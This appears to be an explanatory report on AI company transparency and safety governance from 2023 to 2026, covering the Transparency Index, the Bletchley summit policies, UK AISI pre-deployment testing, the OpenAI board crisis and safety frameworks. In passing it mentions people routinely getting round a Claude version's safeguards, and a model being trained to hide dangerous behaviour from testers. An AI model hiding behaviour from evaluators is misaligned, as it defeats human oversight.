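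In February 2025, a journal published a revised version of the paper, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It kept the headline scores but added a warning about "uneven costs", saying that companies with larger legal teams or more staff who write documentation would probably do better. This is close to the critics' "pay-to-win" objection, although the passage does not credit them.

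### Why the average rose to 58 and fell to 41

Researchers have published two further editions of the index:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who compiled the information | Researchers | The companies | Seven companies; researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

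In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, then made those reports public. The companies could include information they had never published, and they disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If every one of those disclosures had earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the 2023 figure.

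The companies disclosed new information, much of which the public would probably not have received without the index. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the index had probably contributed to the improvement. But part of the rise in scores came from asking the companies directly, so the rise does not show how much they would have disclosed without the index.

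The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because the questions changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made many of them stricter. A company could no longer earn a point by describing a language model as capable of "text generation". It had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A test now counted as repeatable only if the company had published its code and prompts. Five of ten companies met the earlier indicator for tests of abilities in 2023, but two of 13 met the stricter one in 2025. That decline may partly reflect the new standard and partly a change in what companies disclosed.

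Some changes addressed the critics' 2023 complaints. EleutherAI had complained that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they use. Under the new rules, a company could earn the point for energy use by saying it lacked the information and naming who had it. The researchers also dropped the questions about government inquiries and the number of people affected. Releasing a model's weights still earned only one point directly.

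The 2025 edition also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. All four scored below the average, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14 points each. Several companies from the 2023 edition were missing, including Hugging Face, Stability AI and Cohere.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Based on the published scores, the seven companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged about 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged about 25. Writing a report probably raises a company's score, but more open companies may also be more willing to write one. Anthropic did not submit a report in 2025, yet it outscored Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which did.

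Companies also gained more from discussing their scores, an average of 9.71 points in 2025 compared with 1.25 in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in 2025. These gains support the critics' claim that effort affects the score. But money alone does not explain the results, since Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google or Amazon, came second and third behind IBM.

For companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, but missed information that people had found for eight. Researchers checked everything the agent found. The result makes the critics' complaint about overlooked documents more plausible, since the 2023 scores relied on human searches alone.

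Comparisons between companies within one edition are therefore more reliable than comparisons between years. A small fall, such as Amazon's two points or Anthropic's five between 2024 and 2025, may mean only that the questions had become harder. Mistral's fall of 37 points is hard to interpret because the company stopped writing its own report. Meta submitted a report in both years, so its fall of 29 points is better evidence of a real decline, though the change in questions may account for part of it.

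Individual disclosures are firmer evidence of change. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. It disclosed none of these for the model scored in 2025, though its total score was still among the highest.

The total score remained a poor guide to what companies disclosed about safety. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in 2025, and it received no points for the computing power behind its model o3. But it met 80% of the indicators on the safeguards built into the model, tying with Anthropic and IBM for the highest share. Meta met none of them, although its overall score was close to OpenAI's.

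Eight of the 13 companies now described how they protected their model weights, more than before, and some did so in response to the index. The study of the White House commitments had found the least evidence on this subject. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well their models' safeguards worked. As in 2023, no company published enough for outsiders to repeat those tests.

In early December 2026, the index's website, maintained by Bommasani and colleagues, still listed the 2025 edition as the latest. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) separately examined how 13 organisations publicly documented their models' effects. It found uneven progress and warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focused on information that companies disclose privately.

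## The safety policies published for the UK summit, October and November 2023

Nine days after Stanford released its transparency scores, leading AI companies published answers to safety questions from the British government. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had requested the answers in September. The government wanted them published before 1 November, when it opened the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

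### What the government asked for

The government asked each company for its policies in nine areas. Six of these resembled promises the companies had made to the White House in July: testing and red teaming, reporting on models, security, handling reports of faults, labelling AI-generated material, and research on risks. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which meant if-then promises like Anthropic's.

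The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, the same day as the companies' answers, listed practices that companies might follow. Some were quite demanding. Companies would define their danger thresholds through tests so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Campos had complained that month that Anthropic's thresholds were too vague for such agreement. Companies would also inform the authorities when a model crossed a threshold, and again before releasing it.

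The listed practices were voluntary. The government called the list a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

Donelan argued that publishing the policies would increase public trust in AI and so lead more people to use it, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also hoped that companies would learn from each other and that readers would use its list to compare them. This second argument is better, because outsiders did compare the policies within days, whereas a well-written policy can win the public's trust whether or not the company follows it.

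### How the companies' answers differed

The answers on scaling varied most. Anthropic already had a scaling policy in force. OpenAI was still writing one, which it called "risk-informed" because a model's abilities could increase dramatically "without significant increase in scale". Google DeepMind wrote that it was preparing its risk management "for future generations of frontier models". Amazon and Meta had not published a scaling policy either.

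Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy. It had some reason to do this because it relied on OpenAI's models, but it also customised those models and decided when to launch its own products. A policy written for OpenAI might not have covered decisions such as launching Bing Chat.

The older companies had more to report on security. Google DeepMind described the protections it shared with the rest of Google, including "a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse". Amazon described in detail how it guarded its data centres. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* called "ensuring the security of its models and other sensitive artifacts" an important part of the company's mission, but Anthropic was only two years old and had no comparable record to cite.

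The companies offered the least on **outside evaluation**. Amazon did not commit to third-party audits. No company invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none did particularly well on sharing information with governments. The companies had promised the White House that outside experts would red-team their models, but looking for faults in a model does not check whether the company did what it claims, as an audit can.

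### The Leverhulme scores

These judgements about outside evaluation come from *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices in the government's list. Fifteen academics and other specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and security then compared each company's policy with those practices, giving two points if the policy met a practice, one if it might have, and none if it did not. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

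| Company | Score | Strongest subject | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Scaling | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Good across most areas | Scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security | Scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Physical security | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Research on risks | Security and misuse |

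Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, or about 69 out of 84. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reported that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but Anthropic could have earned 69 points by clearly meeting 34 practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 and possibly meeting the other 15. OpenAI was one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the order of those three means little.

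Every practice also counted equally. All six companies received full marks for conducting research to advance AI safety, a standard the reviewers suspected was too vague. That research counted as much as being ready to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it, a standard none of the companies met.

The review covers six companies, but the UK Government's page linking to the companies' policies also lists a seventh, Inflection. The government's announcement of 27 October named only the other six, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing as the summit opened, called Inflection "a late addition to the list". The reviewers evidently worked from the original six, so the missing score doesn't indicate that Inflection's policy was especially bad.

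The scores measure what the companies wrote, and nobody checked whether they did what they said. Microsoft scored well on security because it described good controls, but its score was not based on any attempt to break in. Anthropic lost points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about its users' data. It may have checked its other training data without saying so.

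A low score also does not mean that a company broke an agreed rule. The reviewers called the 42 items "best practices", but the government had said that no best practices yet existed for frontier AI. Meta's score partly reflects its decision to let people download its models, which rules out many of the usual protections against misuse. The government had not asked Meta to reverse that decision.

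### What Soares and Gray made of the policies

In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares thought all six companies deserved an F because he considered any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans unacceptably risky. No policy that let a company continue such work could have satisfied him, so his ranking of the companies is more informative than his grades.

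He ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely, agreed, except that he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Both men put OpenAI well ahead of Google DeepMind, unlike the Leverhulme reviewers, who assessed only how well each policy matched the government's list.

Soares at first preferred Microsoft's answer to Google DeepMind's, but Gray changed his mind. Google DeepMind discussed the possibility that a model might help someone "assemble a bioweapon", whereas Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear risks. But Gray also noticed that Google DeepMind changed the subject in its answer about monitoring misuse. The company described using records from AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to measure the benefits to researchers, but did not describe looking for users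 who might be designing harmful proteins.

Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents alone. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of faults and another up to $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a serious assessment would also require looking at the companies' records.

Soares found independent risk assessments missing from the government's request, so he proposed that a panel of actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers, judge how much danger each company posed. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether a company should be allowed to continue, or how much it should pay the public for the risk.

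The government's list did mention independent audits. But an auditor who checks a company against its own policy may approve the company even if the policy is inadequate, while Soares's actuaries would estimate the danger that remained. Such an estimate would be useful even to people who don't share his pessimism. However, actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and there were none for the catastrophes he had in mind.

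### What the testing agreement said

On the second day of the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said they would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The press described the agreement similarly, though UKTN (2023), a technology news site, noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

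The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement by the chair of the meeting and is much weaker than Sunak's description. The participants recognised the importance of bringing together governments and AI developers "to collaborate on testing the next generation" of models. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The statement says that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but in it no company promises to let a government test a model before release. It also does not specify what should happen if a test reveals a serious danger.

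| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |

Officials counted nine developers because Google and Google DeepMind belong to the same group. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but was not part of this agreement. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said the British government had reserved the session for countries with similar values and a history of cooperating on security.

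Six days later, Clifford described the agreement to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saying that before releasing their next models, the companies would "work with Governments, including national security actors, to do pre-deployment testing" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The committee's report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quoted this promise and cited the chair's statement as the source. The words are Clifford's and do not appear in that statement. He may have been reporting what the companies said in private, but they had not put it in the published text.

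Clifford gave two good reasons for governments to do such tests. Companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst dangers. They also face more pressure to hurry than OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4, before it had a major rival with a similar chatbot. He thought governments should test a model in at least the form the public would receive, so if people could download or fine-tune it, the testers should be able to as well. ARC's work on GPT-4 would not have met this standard, because ARC never had the version OpenAI released.

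The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes statements from company leaders welcoming the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was to carry out the tests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, applauded an institute "with its own testing capacity". Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop "effective and workable benchmarks", and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services committed to "collaborating with government and industry". None of the statements mentioned access to unreleased models.

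### The access Britain received

Three companies had already made a more specific promise. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in May 2023 Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test their latest models before release. He announced this in June as "early or priority access", before his officials had worked out what it meant.

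The officials first asked for the model weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and especially because other governments might then ask for them too. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. In return for testing on the companies' computers, they wanted assurance that employees could not watch, since a company that knew the questions might train its model to hide dangerous behaviour. The companies agreed not to keep records of the tests.

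In February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. These were reasonable questions, because a company can't easily plan a launch around a test of unknown length. Such uncertainty might make a company hesitate to give access, but it doesn't show whether the company had promised to.

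Two months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The Commons committee was concerned by the report but did not treat it as proven. It asked the government to name any company that had refused access, and to disclose which models AISI had tested, what the institute had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result.

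In its press release, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called such a refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement. It was a breach of the agreement as Sunak and Clifford described it, but not of the published text. Anthropic and OpenAI were more open to criticism than Meta because of what they had told Sunak in May 2023, although even the phrase "early or priority access" did not specify a date.

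In January 2025 the government replied to the committee that it was still working to secure access agreements, according to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. By then AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people familiar with the Gemini test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks.

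CEPA, a Washington think tank, later reported that AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to their models before release. It did not list Meta, Amazon, Mistral, xAI or Inflection, the other developers at the Bletchley session. AISI, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now advertises "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" on its website.

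In these tests, a public body with no product to sell examined the companies' safety claims, which had rarely happened in 2023. In joint tests with its American counterpart, AISI found that people could "routinely" get round the safeguards of one version of Claude. But the public often cannot learn what AISI found or whether the company responded. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI said that its results often contained sensitive material and that it never endorsed a model as safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could probably be done only inside the companies.

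AISI also depended on the companies' goodwill, which Irving acknowledged was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A 2026 US executive order provided for companies to voluntarily show certain powerful models to the American government before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the London defence think tank RUSI. If companies do this and keep to their launch dates, British testers will have less time with those models before their public release.

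## OpenAI's board, its safety processes and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, fifteen days after companies and governments discussed testing at Bletchley Park. He returned to the job five days after his dismissal. The directors had more legal power over a frontier developer than any regulator did, and they could ask for documents that no journalist or academic could see. But several of them later said they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety.

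### A non-profit board and a shared safety board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the non-profit's board would control this company. The company's main legal duty was to advance the aims of OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it meant losing their whole stake. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring.

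OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

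A board with these powers could refuse a profitable release, or dismiss a chief executive who insisted on it, without breaking a duty to shareholders. But the board did not run the company day to day, so it depended on managers to tell it what they were building and which checks they had carried out.

One of those checks was the Deployment Safety Board, a committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft that was supposed to review new models before release. Sharing the committee made sense because Microsoft built products on OpenAI's models, so a model could reach the public through either company. The committee was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The directors could judge how well it worked only if they knew what it had reviewed and approved.

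### The five days

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three of the 2019 directors had left, so four votes now made a majority.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He gathered about 70 pages of internal messages and sent them to fellow directors in a form that would disappear. Relations between Altman and Toner were also poor. Toner later said that after she published a research paper, Altman lied to other directors to try to remove her, Techzine reported.

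On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman at a virtual meeting and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit in protest, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples and did not say whether the problem concerned safety, money or something else.

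Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Altman worked from his house in San Francisco to organise his return. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to employees who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He later said he had done so to save the company. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined it. Toner and McCauley left.

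The contracts that put the mission before profit prevented investors from suing the directors for ignoring their returns, but employees could still resign. The board therefore needed to persuade the staff, and it had given them almost no information to judge its decision by.

In December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). This became the usual account, but later disclosures made the distinction less clear.

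### What Altman told the directors about safety

Toner gave more detail, though not under oath, on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and was "in some cases outright lying", as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Techzine, she also said that he had several times given directors incorrect information about OpenAI's safety processes.

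This is compatible with what she had said in December. A director who learns that the chief executive has misdescribed a safety review may conclude that his dishonesty prevents the board from overseeing the company, without having an opinion on whether the model is dangerous.

Two incidents that later became public fit her description. One concerned features of GPT-4. An excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes a similar account in a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, in which Toner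 asked for the documents and found that the committee had not approved the most controversial features.

The two accounts agree on the main point, but both may come from Toner or from people she told, and they are reporters' accounts rather than sworn statements. The committee's records would show whether it had approved the features. Toner evidently saw some of those records, but outsiders have not.

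The other incident was Microsoft's test in India before the public launch of Bing Chat. According to Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. The New Yorker, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reports that an employee asked McCauley as she left a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

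Hilton's remark somewhat strengthens the evidence for this incident, because he spoke under his own name and was not a director defending the decision to dismiss Altman. However, he too was speaking to journalists and not in court. The New Yorker says Microsoft used an early version of ChatGPT and Hagey says it used GPT-4, but the accounts agree that Microsoft did not wait for the review.

The India test also shows a weakness in the committee. Microsoft helped run the committee and was one of the two companies it was supposed to restrain. If Microsoft could give users a model before the review, the committee worked only when both companies chose to wait for it. OpenAI's directors could object only once they knew about the test, and they learned of it by chance.

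### How the new directors and their lawyers replied

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners.

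OpenAI's new directors relied on this finding when they answered Toner. Gupta reported that Taylor, who now chaired the board, said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues" and repeated the list of things that had not motivated the dismissal. He and Summers also wrote in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

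Neither reply answers Toner's claim that Altman had misinformed the directors about safety processes. WilmerHale's finding concerns why the directors acted, so it and Toner's claim can both be true. The firm also concluded that the old board's public statement, which gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason, accurately described why the board acted. That does not prove that Altman had misled anyone, but it hardly counts against Toner's claim.

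The published summary does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, the GPT-4 features or the India test. It also does not explain why trust broke down, an omission Fortune noted at the time. WilmerHale may have examined all of these matters, but OpenAI published fewer than 400 words of findings from an outside review of 30,000 documents, and the public cannot see the evidence behind them. The New Yorker reported that the new directors had received oral briefings. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received a briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this a lie.

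### What witnesses said in *Musk v. OpenAI*

More evidence came out in court. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then ran a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk promised to appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what witnesses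 said about Altman or about OpenAI's safety work.

Their testimony is still useful because they gave it under oath. The following points come from the Associated Press report by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, from Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and from The Mendocino Voice (2026):

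| Witness | Role in 2023 | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Tasha McCauley | Director | The board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman said |
| Helen Toner | Director | There was no single cause, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | He had written to the board about a "consistent pattern of lying" |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive |
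| Shivon Zilis | Director until early 2023 | The board was extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | He believes he is honest and trustworthy |

These witnesses had different interests. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were defending their own decision. Zilis worked for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati is harder to call partisan because she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, although she had also shared her concerns with the board and later founded a competing company. People on both sides of the dismissal described the same behaviour under oath, so it is reasonable to believe that the directors had grounds for distrust.

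Most of this testimony, however, is about Altman's character, and little of it is about particular safety reviews. The main exception is Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism. This is the most direct sworn evidence that Altman gave a colleague false information about a safety process, but it does not cover what he told the directors.

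AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* adds that Murati made sure the model went through the review anyway. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati was talking about the same model, the lawyer was wrong to assume that it was released without a review. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion on assumed facts and could not confirm them.

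Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety in OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products during her years there. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, and she doubted that the company could achieve its mission without work like the team's. Under cross-examination she accepted that developing commercial AI required enormous computing power, but said that the mission did not necessarily require it. OpenAI's lawyers had a fair point, since a company that cannot afford to build leading models may have little influence over how others build them. But the need for revenue does not explain why OpenAI dissolved the team.

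Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The three directors OpenAI added in March 2024 had backgrounds in philanthropy, law and consumer technology. The board has since added Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

OpenAI's corporate structure has also changed. Since October 2025 the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and also consider the interests of its shareholders and others. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so the same people must look after the mission and the business.

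### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI made one of its most specific safety promises of 2023 in July, when it announced a "superalignment" team. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, would lead the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date", potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to the New Yorker.

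A percentage looks easy to check, but an outsider would have needed to know several things that OpenAI had not disclosed:

- **The total.** OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023.
- **The meaning of "secured".** The word could cover only the machines OpenAI was already using, or also those it had a contract to use later.
- **The schedule.** A fifth of the total could arrive evenly over four years, or mostly in the last one.
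- **The unit.** A fifth of the chips is much less than a fifth of the computing power if the team gets the oldest ones.

The words "to date" also meant that the promised share of OpenAI's total capacity would shrink as that capacity grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and promised the team 20. If capacity then grew to 400 units, the team's full 20 would be only 5% of the total. A low share in 2024 would therefore not by itself prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

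Growth in OpenAI's total computing capacity is unlikely to explain the reported shortfall. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised amount. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. For 2% to equal a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity, total capacity would have had to grow tenfold. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it, according to Fortune (2024).

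Because the team no longer exists, OpenAI would have a weak case if it argued that it had four years to deliver. Counting safety research elsewhere in the company would change the promise, which was to a particular effort. The New Yorker reports that OpenAI disputes a narrower point, the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. According to the same article, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

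The evidence so far favours the researchers. None of the people who gave these accounts was under oath, and the four who gave the figure were anonymous. But Leike led the team and spoke under his own name, and the accounts from 2024 and 2026 agree. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the July 2023 total and how much of it the team used.

Although OpenAI apparently did not keep the promise, Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". It gave researchers who might have left over safety a reason to stay. Like the public, they could not check the total, and only the people requesting machines could see that they were not arriving.

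### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Those people could have told the public, but OpenAI gave them a strong reason not to. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees that equity was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

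Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew, but it does show that the provision was part of the company's formal arrangements and not something junior staff had improvised. OpenAI removed the threat and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

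The threat may have had an effect even though OpenAI never carried it out. An employee deciding whether to speak in 2023 could not know that the company would later back down, so the silence of former staff that year is poor evidence that they were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work. In March 2024 the new board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gave the directors a way to hear about something like the India test without depending on Altman, but anyone who wanted to warn the public still had to consider the exit agreement.

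## Outside checks and legal duties, 2024 to December 2026

In 2023, even OpenAI's directors could not always check what they heard about the company's safety reviews. Outsiders had to take much more on trust, including whether a company followed its own safety policy and whether its safeguards worked. By December 2026, lawmakers had turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties, and a few evaluators had examined evidence that the companies had not shared with any outsider in 2023.

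### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The British and South Korean governments held a second AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models' risks below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The signatories faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

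The commitments spread Anthropic and OpenAI's if-then approach through much of the industry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder to tell what the framework obliges the company to do. Campos's organisation, SaferAI, investigated this in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported their 780 judgements with quotations and reasons.

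Under this approach, a company first sets a risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm it will accept. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the company instead measures how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. For example, a hypothetical company might decide that if more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory exercise with the model's help, its filters must stop 99% of attempts by skilled attackers. It would also have to explain why those figures keep the risk within its tolerance. An outsider could then check the measurements and challenge the explanation.

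The frameworks fell far short of this standard. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best performer on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
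| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

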